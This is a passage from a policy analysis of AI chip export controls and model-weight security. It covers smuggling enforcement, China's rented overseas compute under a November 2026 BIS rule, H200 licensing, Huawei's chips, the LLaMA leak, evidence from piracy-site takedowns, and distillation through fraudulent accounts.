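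CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS spent about $55 million a year on export enforcement. The bureau's enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms while Congress and the White House gave it more work after Russia invaded Ukraine. American drug enforcement costs hundreds of times as much. Extra money may achieve more against chip smuggling than against drugs, because chip smuggling has few investigators and the control is new, but nobody has measured how many chips another investigator would stop.

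CNAS also suggested paying whistleblowers. A similar scheme at the American financial regulator has helped collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. Payments might work against chip smuggling too, because a large diversion involves sales staff, warehouse workers and shippers who can see that something is wrong. By contrast, few people inside a drug organisation could safely report it to the government.

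Another proposal is to have the chips help prove where they are. A trusted computer at a known location would send a message to a chip, which would reply using a secret key that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply reaches a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the message and reply have travelled at most 2,000 kilometres in total, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore, which would rule out mainland China.

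A slow reply would prove much less, because ordinary network delays can add many milliseconds. A chip disconnected from the internet wouldn't reply at all, but investigators could still see which chips had stopped replying and who had bought them. At present they often have to visit a data centre in person, and the Supermicro case suggests that a determined seller can mislead them. Each chip's key would have to stay secret, because anyone who copied it could reply from somewhere else.

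CNAS thinks the government could encourage location checks without a new law, by making them a condition of export licences. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed to make them compulsory for advanced chips and to require exporters to report signs of diversion. Nvidia has since developed a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told senators would help detect and prevent diversion.

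Location checks would do more to stop future smuggling than to deal with chips already in China. The owners of those chips have no reason to install software that would reveal the chips' location, and Nvidia can't pressure them by threatening to withdraw support because it already refuses to provide any.

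## What do Chinese firms use when they cannot buy restricted chips?

Besides buying smuggled chips, Chinese companies that can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips can rent them in data centres abroad, buy weaker or older chips under American licence, buy Chinese chips, or get more work out of the chips they already have. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that China had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents from all sources, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with American-designed chips supplying about 65 per cent of it.

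### Renting chips abroad

A company in Beijing can send its data and software to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result. The chips stay outside China, but they are the same ones the company can't buy, and it can use far more of them together than a smuggler could easily supply. The main drawback is that a foreign government can cut off access.

IFP put China's rented computing power at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and expected it to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* places about three-quarters of it in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) estimates that renting provides about a fifth of China's total computing power, but a third of what is suitable for training the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100s. These shares are rough,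 since in April ChinaTalk had estimated that renting provided more than a third of the total. Even so, IFP's and ChinaTalk's estimates of rented computing power both exceed 660,000 H100-equivalents, the central estimate for smuggling through 2025 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks Alibaba and ByteDance trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs that four Chinese developers used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200 and B300, for six leading models. His method can't show whether they rented the chips or used smuggled ones.

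Renting seemed to be legal because American export rules cover goods, software and technology sent abroad. BIS, the agency that enforces the rules, had advised that a company selling computing power sends its customer none of these things, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Malaysian firm could therefore buy chips lawfully and rent access to them to a Chinese customer. In October 2023, BIS banned exports to third countries "for" companies based in China, but it didn't say whether renting counted.

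Carnegie wrote in May 2026 that BIS could have restricted renting by attaching conditions to chip export licences. Carnegie thought officials had held back because they didn't yet see an imminent threat. It also suggested that Chinese companies preferred Southeast Asia to the United States because American intelligence agencies have more power to monitor data centres at home.

### The November 2026 rule

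A BIS rule on rented computing took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The rule treats a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese. It also covers companies from Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran.

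A chip's total processing performance is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 does about 989.5 trillion such steps per second with 8-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 223 B300s would exceed the limit. Either would be a very small cluster for a company training leading models.

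Data centres that share workloads count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the rule also applies when a customer from another country trains or supplies models for a Chinese company.

Chip sellers have to find out which companies rent computing from the data centres they supply, and need evidence that each data centre has checked whether Chinese owners control any of those companies. If the data centre won't provide this, BIS will presume that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead with the sale. Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule doesn't define "significant volume".

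The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Epoch AI found one sign of diversion in trade records for 2024–25, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. Buyers headquartered in the United States don't need these licences if their suppliers file monthly reports, according to National Law Review (2026). The rule also removed an unenforced control on exports of model weights.

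BIS says that part of the ban on renting has existed since 2023, because a seller already needed a licence if a Chinese company was going to use more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Many of them could reasonably have relied on the agency's earlier advice.

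WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote computing, but Congress hasn't passed it. A data-centre company facing large losses would have good reason to challenge the rule in court.

The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, which is its clearest gap. A Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects the government to deal with this. The rule also exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those online shops use. Officials may struggle to tell from outside whether a cluster is ranking videos or training a chatbot.

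Chinese companies could also rent many small clusters that each stay below the limit. Replacing 1.2 million H100s this way would take almost 1,600 separate data centres. Malaysia had only 55 operating in November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026). Small clusters would be useful for running finished models, but combining them to train a large one would make them "linked" and put them over the limit.

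### Early effects of the rule

The evidence covers only the first few weeks. Lenders have become more cautious, in addition to the changes in rental prices described earlier. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Nobody had reported a cancelled deal.

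On 24 November, the United States also blacklisted Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with the unexplained gap in its chip count, and six related entities. According to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026), the Malaysian government then arranged to tell data centres not to host or serve any of the seven.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for chips. If she is right, the rule will reduce Chinese access at little cost to Nvidia, because those customers will buy the chips instead.

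All this suggests that lenders and operators take the rule seriously, but existing providers can keep serving Chinese customers until February. After that, the rule's effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants and whether it punishes violations. According to ChinaTalk, the rule could substantially reduce China's computing power, but the Commerce Department is unlikely to enforce it.

### Weaker and older chips sold under licence

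The H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, had only about 15 per cent of an H100's processing power, but Chinese companies still wanted it badly. Shilov (2025), in *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x*, relays a report that they spent more than $16 billion on H20s in the first three months of 2025. Much of this was probably for orders that never arrived, because Epoch AI counts less than $18 billion of H20 imports in total before the April restriction.

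The H200 is a much better substitute. It has the same processing power as the H100 and better memory, though a B300 scores 3.4 times as high on the American government's measure. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that Chinese chips still can't match the capabilities that make the H200 useful for training.

President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including that sales to China couldn't exceed half of Nvidia's sales of the chip for use in the United States. A laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips, which faced a 25 per cent tariff there.

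American officials approved sales of H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government kept most of the chips out. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Chinese officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 altogether and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference (running a finished model).

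By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting approval. That stockpile had nearly as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in through 2025. The grey-market price of an H200 server had tripled in a year, and Beijing's import limits contributed at least as much to the shortage as American controls did.

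The figure of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people and may be too high. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. At $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 chips. If the 600,000 figure is right, Nvidia must have sold most of the stockpile in other quarters or shipped chips that it hadn't yet counted as sales.

On 17 November, Kress said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed H200s and similar chips to China. She didn't explain why or say whether sales would resume.

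Chinese companies have since turned to Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a card that few would have wanted earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of them for about $11,400 each, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia designed the card for powerful desktop computers, not for large clusters, and the buyers mainly want it for inference. Some of them had refused to order a similar card in 2025 because they thought it was too expensive and hoped Washington would soon allow better ones.

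Most of these orders will probably go unfilled. One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5 to 10 per cent of what they requested, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards for the three companies. Buyers who expect rationing may ask for more than they need, so the orders probably exaggerate demand.

### Chinese chips

Huawei is China's leading maker of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. According to ServerNews, Epoch AI estimates that all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will together have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of the chips Nvidia ships worldwide.

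A chip's usefulness also depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read from memory each second. A model has to read its weights from memory as it produces each word. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes and the chip reads 4 terabytes a second, it can read them at most 40 times a second. A chip with twice the bandwidth can produce text for a single user up to twice as fast, even if its processor is no better. The Russian report *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) gives these figures:

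| Chip | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 (planned for early 2027) | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 (planned for 2028) | 14.4 |

If Huawei delivers the Ascend 960 as planned, it will overtake the B300 on this measure, though the B300 will be more than a year old by then. That wouldn't make it a better chip overall, because training depends heavily on processing power and on how quickly chips exchange data. Leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia's chips and use Chinese ones to run them, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

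Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and says it will soon be able to link 100,000 in one cluster. But if a chip does a third of the work of a stronger one, a customer needs three times as many, and each one needs its own memory.

Memory is the tightest bottleneck. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. American controls have cut Chinese companies off from the latest HBM made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. No Chinese company yet makes it in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei uses memory it designed itself but hasn't said who manufactures it.

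*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Huawei has told some clients to supply their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and that smugglers bring it into China through Hong Kong. A Chinese chip can therefore still depend on smuggled foreign memory.

Separate controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many advanced processors Chinese factories can produce. Chinese designers could once have their chips made abroad, but the November rule makes this harder. Huawei can't meet demand and recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent, blaming a shortage of components.

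Buyers are planning large purchases anyway. DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs to run its models in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. Huawei has also moved the launch of the Ascend 960's training version from late 2027 to the first quarter. The new date doesn't show how many chips Huawei will be able to make, and its chairman didn't address the manufacturing problems when he announced the change.

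### Doing more with each chip

Engineers can reduce the computing power a model needs by splitting it into many parts and using only a few of them for each word, or by storing its weights as shorter numbers that take up less memory. DeepSeek became famous for such savings in January 2025, when it released a model that rivalled leading American ones and claimed to have trained it for $6 million. American companies were spending tens of millions, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. But American companies can adopt the same methods, so efficiency helps China build better models with the chips it has but does not necessarily close the gap with America.

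IFP estimates that Chinese models are about 6.5 months behind American ones, although American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for training. The ratio for total computing power must be smaller, because ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April that China had access to about an eighth of the world's supply.

According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), IFP calculated that a 16-fold difference should put China about 13 months behind. IFP estimates that distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model, closes roughly half of that gap, which would explain the remaining 6.5 months. Distillation saves computing power, but it requires another company to have built a better model first.

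These figures also give a rough estimate of the November rule's possible effect. If a 16-fold difference in computing power, or four halvings, puts China 13 months behind, each halving adds a little over three months. Losing all its rented chips would remove a third of China's computing power suitable for advanced training and put it about two months further behind. ChinaTalk says the rule could gain the United States six months. It describes this as a lead in computing power, which may not produce an equal lead in model quality, and it may also expect that rented computing would have grown quickly without the rule.

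Chinese companies could also leave fewer chips idle. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* uses a central estimate that 20 per cent of the country's installed AI chips are working at any given moment, with a range of 10 to 30 per cent. Raising that share from 20 to 30 per cent would let China do 50 per cent more computing with the same chips. But the estimate is disputed, and it is hard to reconcile with the high prices of new servers unless many of the idle chips are too old or too scattered to be useful.

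### Do the controls defeat themselves?

Critics of the controls argue that they will eventually strengthen China's chip industry. When Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips. Their engineers also learn to write software for Huawei's products, which makes it easier for the companies to stay with Huawei later. In *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*, Sen quotes an investment strategist who thinks the controls give Chinese suppliers a larger captive market. Huang has made much the same case for selling to China, though Nvidia would profit from those sales. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, defended the H200 sales as good for the American technology industry.

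Supporters of the controls reply that China would have tried to replace American chips anyway. Its government made semiconductors a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan, announced in 2015, seven years before the first broad controls on AI chips. It also kept H200s out after Washington had agreed to allow their sale, even though Chinese companies badly needed computing power. The controls may not help Huawei much if Beijing protects it even when American chips are for sale.

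Beijing's resistance to the H200 isn't conclusive, because the controls may have caused it. A government that has seen the United States cut off supplies has good reason not to depend on American supplies again. The controls could therefore have accelerated China's efforts to become self-sufficient, even if those efforts began earlier.

So far, though, the controls have probably reduced China's total computing power. IFP's forecast implies that Chinese-designed chips will supply about 3 million H100-equivalents in 2027. Even if none of those chips would have existed without the controls, they would replace only about a year of the Nvidia purchases that Huang said the controls were preventing, though his figure may be too high. The critics' case is stronger as a prediction about the 2030s.

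Whether the critics are right also depends on which control they mean. Banning sales of finished chips increases demand for Huawei's products, but controls on memory and chipmaking equipment limit how many it can make. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so extra demand can't raise its output much in the short run. While that lasts, more H200s would mostly add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei's chips, though they might still reduce the high prices that help pay for Huawei's expansion.

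The value of a delay depends on how quickly AI develops. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) puts recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, at the centre of the debate. If AI systems soon speed up their own development, a lead of a year or two could be decisive, and it would matter much less if China's industry caught up in 2035. If progress is slower, the United States might give up a large market for a lead that doesn't last.

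Researchers could test the two views by looking at Chinese investment. If the controls are driving investment, spending on new chip factories should have risen sharply above what companies had already planned after October 2022, and again after the H20 restriction in April 2025. It should also have grown faster for restricted products than for similar ones that China could still import. China's main memory makers had a record year in 2026, but none of them makes restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. That suggests Chinese industry can grow while foreign rivals are still allowed to sell to China, and that a ban doesn't quickly produce a domestic replacement. The comparison is limited, though, because HBM is harder to make than other memory and equipment controls may have held back its production.

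If Huawei's chip output jumps once Chinese factories can make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, a shortage of HBM was holding it back, and the controls on memory will have delayed it. If output hardly changes, something else was the main constraint.

The best test of whether the controls have created a lasting rival to Nvidia would be to let Chinese companies choose freely between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's. If most stayed with Huawei at similar prices and performance, that would be strong evidence for the critics' view. The rush to order Nvidia's desktop cards suggests that many would go back to Nvidia. Neither government seems likely to allow a free choice soon, because Washington still bans Nvidia's best chips and Beijing restricts even the older ones.

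## Can enforcement keep model weights out of circulation?

Model weights are much harder to control than chips because they are a file that can be copied. Smuggling a server into China supplies only that server, whereas many people can download a leading model's weights once someone puts them online. Governments and AI companies can keep weights scarce as long as they control everyone who has a copy. After a leak, enforcement can make the file harder to find, which deters some people but probably few of those determined to misuse it.

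### Why seizing copies doesn't reduce the supply

To replace a kilogram of cocaine that police have seized, someone has to produce and smuggle another, but anyone with another copy of a deleted file can replace it with almost no effort. Suppose 1,000 people each have a copy of a leaked model and the number of copies doubles every day. If investigators delete 99 per cent of the copies, the remaining 10 will become 1,280 within a week.

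Even a very large model doesn't take long to copy. One with 1.05 trillion parameters (the learned numbers), each stored in 8 bits, takes up about 1.05 terabytes. A fast office connection carrying one gigabit a second could transfer it in 2 hours and 20 minutes. A home connection a tenth as fast would take about a day.

Drug users have to keep buying, so a shortage eventually affects even people who have stored some. But model weights don't run out, so someone who downloads them during a brief lapse in control can use them for years.

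The developer also loses control over what people do with a leaked model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts. But someone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, and the company won't see their requests.

But a theft doesn't always lead to a public leak. An intelligence service that stole a model would have good reason to keep it to itself, since publishing the weights would help rivals and reveal the theft. One government could therefore obtain the weights without making them easier for anyone else to get.

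### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta offered a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to download the models' weights on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so Meta couldn't stop the copying by getting one server shut down. Meta used copyright complaints to have a download tool removed from GitHub, where programmers share code, but people who already had the weights kept them.

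The smallest LLaMA model had 7 billion parameters, and programmers soon compressed it enough to run on a laptop. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used that model to build a chatbot, Alpaca, for less than $600. They trained it on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model.

The leak of Meta's first Llama model shows that an application form gives little protection once many outsiders have the file. The French company Mistral had a similar problem in January 2024, when it said a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. The Llama leak doesn't show how much a long campaign of takedowns could have reduced use of the leaked weights, because Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download in July 2023.

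### What happened when governments closed piracy sites

The closest evidence on controlling files after a leak comes from studies of film piracy. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) studies the American government's closure of Megaupload, which stored huge numbers of pirated films on its own servers. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) studies the German police's closure of kino.to, which mostly linked to films stored elsewhere. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studies British court orders that made internet providers block piracy sites.

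| Action | Effect on piracy | Effect on legal viewing | Time observed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaupload closed, January 2012 | Not measured | Digital film revenue up 6.5–8.5% | 18 weeks |
| kino.to closed, June 2011 | Its users' visits to piracy sites down 27% | No clear increase | About 6 months |
| 1 site blocked, May 2012 | More visits to other piracy sites | No lasting increase | 3 months |
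| 19 sites blocked, November 2013 | Fewer visits to some types of piracy site | Visits to paid services up 8% | 3 months |
| 53 sites blocked, November 2014 | Fewer visits, even to unblocked sites | Visits to paid services up 7–12% | 3 months |

Danaher and Smith compared 12 countries where Megaupload had been popular to different degrees. In the month before the closure, just under 2 per cent of American internet users visited it or its sister site, against nearly 17 per cent in Spain. After the closure, sales rose more in the countries where more people had used it, and the same pattern didn't appear a year later. They found no clear sign of the effect fading within 18 weeks.

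But most of Megaupload's users didn't start buying films. The two sites had attracted about 24 million visitors in the month before the closure, which led to roughly 53,000 to 66,000 extra digital purchases and rentals a week, or one for every 360 to 450 visitors. The true response was probably larger, because the data covered only three studios and left out DVDs and cinema tickets.

Kino.to's users found replacements quickly after it was shut down. Aguiar and his colleagues tracked the browsing of 5,000 people each in Germany, France, Italy and Britain. The site had received 79 per cent of visits to German piracy streaming sites, but piracy among its users fell by only 27 per cent because many switched to other sites. The drop was largest in the first five weeks, and people who already knew another piracy site switched most readily. Across all German users, visits fell by only 4.5 per cent.

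The closure also made the market harder to police. An older competitor and a new site each took about a third of it, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. An earlier version of the study, *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, described the decline in piracy as "short-lived".

Publicity was another problem, as it may have been when police closed darknet drug markets. Germans who had never used kino.to but read news about its closure visited piracy sites about 35 per cent more afterwards. Many of the articles named alternatives. The estimate comes from only 100 readers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But if a takedown of model weights were widely reported, people could easily learn from the coverage where to look for them.

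The British blocks seem to have worked better when they covered many sites. After providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, its users went to other sites or used virtual private networks (VPNs) to get around the block. Blocking 19 or 53 sites left people with fewer familiar alternatives. Danaher and colleagues think the effort of finding a trustworthy site and learning to use it persuaded some to watch legally.

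Those effects were small in absolute terms. The 2014 increase was about one extra viewing session per person every four to six months. The 2013 result is also less certain than it looks, because the data covered ten groups of users instead of individuals, and the result fell just short of the usual standard of significance in a stricter statistical test.

The Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, helps fund the research centre behind the Megaupload and British studies. The researchers say the association had no control over their findings. In *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, Danaher told TorrentFreak that the centre guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds using studio data. The kino.to study, which came from outside the centre, found less benefit, but it also examined a weaker kind of action.

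Danaher and colleagues attribute the different results to whether enforcement removed the films or only a way of finding them. Closing Megaupload removed 25 million gigabytes of stored files and broke the links to them on other sites. The films were still online after kino.to closed. Leaked weights that spread through BitTorrent are more like the kino.to case, because the copies are on users' own computers.

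### Film viewers and determined misusers

These studies measure the average response of people who want something to watch. A viewer may give up after ten minutes and pay for a film. Viewers also need a new file for every film, so a block can inconvenience them repeatedly. Someone planning a cyberattack may be willing to spend days looking for a model, and only has to find it once.

Suppose 10,000 people want a leaked model and 100 of them intend serious harm. A takedown campaign stops 5 of those 100 and 30 per cent of everyone else. Total downloads fall by almost 30 per cent, but 95 of the people who intend serious harm still get the model. Researchers who judged the campaign by total downloads would greatly overestimate its benefit.

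Takedowns may reduce misuse by people who lack skill or persistence, without doing much about the most serious threats. Someone who wants help with fraud but doesn't know how to set up a model may rely on a website that runs it for him. Closing several such websites at once could stop him even though the weights remain available. Reputable companies would also be unlikely to offer a model they knew was stolen.

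### Preventing the first leak

Before a leak, the developer's own interests can support enforcement. A company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model doesn't want competitors to have it. The government only needs to make sure that a few known companies protect their files, rather than find thousands of hidden sellers.

The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, is the main study of how to protect model weights from theft. It lists 38 ways to steal them and defines five levels of security, from one that would stop amateurs to one that would stop the most capable governments. It recommends keeping weights on a small number of closely controlled systems, giving fewer employees access, and preparing for betrayal by insiders. It concludes that stopping the most capable governments would take much more research and investment.

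The size of large models can help defenders. When Anthropic strengthened its security for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. If a company allowed only 10 megabits a second to leave, a thief would need almost ten days to send out 1.05 terabytes. That would give security staff time to notice, although it wouldn't stop someone who carried the data out on a disk.

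Security has to hold at every company with a similarly capable model, because one leak can be enough to put such a model into circulation. Suppose ten companies have models of similar ability and each has a 2 per cent chance of a public leak in a given year. The chance that at least one leaks is 18 per cent over one year and 45 per cent over three. By contrast, if one of ten chip distributors supplies smugglers, the other nine can still keep most of their chips out of China.

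A requirement that improved security at nine companies would therefore achieve much less if the tenth ignored it. The figures are only illustrative, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of a leak.

### The American control that never took effect

The American government tried to restrict weights directly in January 2025, when BIS announced controls on "certain closed" model weights alongside wider limits on chips, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). Companies would have needed a licence to send the most advanced weights to any foreign country, even an ally. Officials would normally have refused licences except for a list of favoured countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025).

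The control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, reaching that threshold in 100 days takes about 29,000 chips. BIS thought no existing model met all the criteria but expected some models to do so soon.

Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models trained with fewer operations than the largest published one. For example, if a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence. The supercomputer controls of the 1990s followed similar reasoning, and the limit rose as powerful machines became widely available.

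BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained on certain American chips. But because published weights were exempt, a Chinese company could have trained a model on Nvidia chips and put the weights online for anyone to download without breaking this rule.

Even if BIS had enforced the control, thieves would have ignored it. Its main effect would probably have been on where companies kept copies of their weights. A developer would have needed permission to put its best model in a foreign data centre, and with fewer copies abroad, spies would have had fewer targets. But foreign customers would have had slower service, and companies operating abroad would have had more work.

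Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but shortly before then BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The agency formally removed the control on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. According to The Vanguard USA, BIS stated in that rule that the earlier framework "has never been enforced". The framework therefore provides no evidence about whether licensing can keep weights scarce.

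The government had meanwhile used export controls to restrict access to models without regulating the export of their weights. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* describes a letter of 12 June 2026 ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A second letter two weeks later restored access for some trusted partners. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions.

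The order could work quickly because customers used these models through Anthropic's servers and didn't have the weights. If Anthropic had published the weights in early June, the government could not have recalled them. The government never published the letters, so outsiders can't easily check exactly what it required or why. President Macron of France warned that such sudden shutdowns could hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depended on them. Such shutdowns could also encourage foreign customers to choose models they can download.

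### How far behind are open-weight models?

Keeping one company's weights secret is much less useful if another company publishes an equally good model. Chinese developers now publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and American licensing rules have little influence on whether they do.

CAISI, an American government centre that tests AI models, found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. In July, it judged another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to Anthropic's Opus 4.6. That model came out in February, about four months before GLM-5.2 in mid-June, though Mondaq describes Opus 4.6 as about six months older.

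In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months, using an index that combines many tests. These figures don't show a steady trend, because they compare different models on different tests. A model can also be close to the leaders at programming but much further behind at something else.

If open-weight models trail the best models by six months, keeping the weights of today's best model secret will keep similar abilities from the public for only about six months. That delay could still be valuable. If a model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, its developer can let software companies use it to fix their products before criminals have anything similar.

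Whether six months is enough depends on how quickly those companies act. A large technology company might install a fix within days, while a hospital might keep using old software for years. For dangers that nobody can fix, such as help with making a weapon, a delay only postpones the problem unless governments use the time to prepare in other ways.

The lag could grow if leading Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, either to earn more revenue or because their government told them to. But that would not affect existing copies. Alibaba's Qwen models have had more than a billion downloads. On Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing models, about 40 per cent of new models adapted from existing ones are based on Qwen.

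### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. Even perfect security around the weights doesn't prevent this, because distillation needs only the model's answers, which the developer sells.

Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could reach that number in ordinary work, which helps explain why such accounts are hard to spot one at a time.

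The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the companies gained. Stanford researchers needed only 52,000 examples to turn a basic language model into Alpaca, a passable chatbot, so even DeepSeek's smaller total could have been useful. But a leading model in 2026 already has most of the skills that Alpaca lacked. Anthropic identified the accounts from its own records, and it has an interest in tighter restrictions on Chinese competitors.

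The Institute for Progress's estimate of how much distillation helps China isn't a direct measurement either. Other efficiency gains could also help explain why Chinese developers are less far behind than their chip shortage would suggest. A better test would be to train the same model twice, once with a competitor's answers and once without.

Developers can close suspicious accounts, check customers' identities and limit how much each customer uses. These measures make distillation harder, but a company that loses an account can try to open another, much as sellers opened accounts elsewhere when police closed darknet markets. Strict checks also inconvenience honest customers. Withholding a model from the public, as with Mythos 5, is the surest way to prevent distillation, but the developer then gives up most of its sales.

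Distillation still doesn't give a competitor an exact copy of the original model. The competitor needs a capable model of its own and enough chips to train it. It also has to wait for the original to become available, so distillation is better suited to catching up than to getting ahead.

### Weights still need hardware

Stolen weights are useless without a computer that can run the model. Even if the model uses only some of its weights for each word, the computer usually has to keep all of them in memory because the next word may need different ones.

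An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model that takes up 1.05 terabytes needs at least 14 H100s just to hold the weights, which in practice means two servers with eight chips each. A B300 has 288 gigabytes, so one eight-chip server can hold the model with plenty of room left for users' conversations.

That is a serious obstacle for a company with millions of users. Suppose one server can answer 500 people at once. Serving a million people at once would take 2,000 servers, which would cost $1.1 billion at $550,000 each. Chinese dealers were asking $3 million per server in December 2026, which would raise the total to $6 billion, and there might not be that many for sale. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely a Chinese company uses a model even when the company has the weights.

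They do much less to stop a small group. In late November 2026, renting a B300 in America cost $7.19 an hour, so eight would cost about $58 an hour, or $1,400 a day. A criminal gang could afford that, and a cloud company might not know which model its customer was running.

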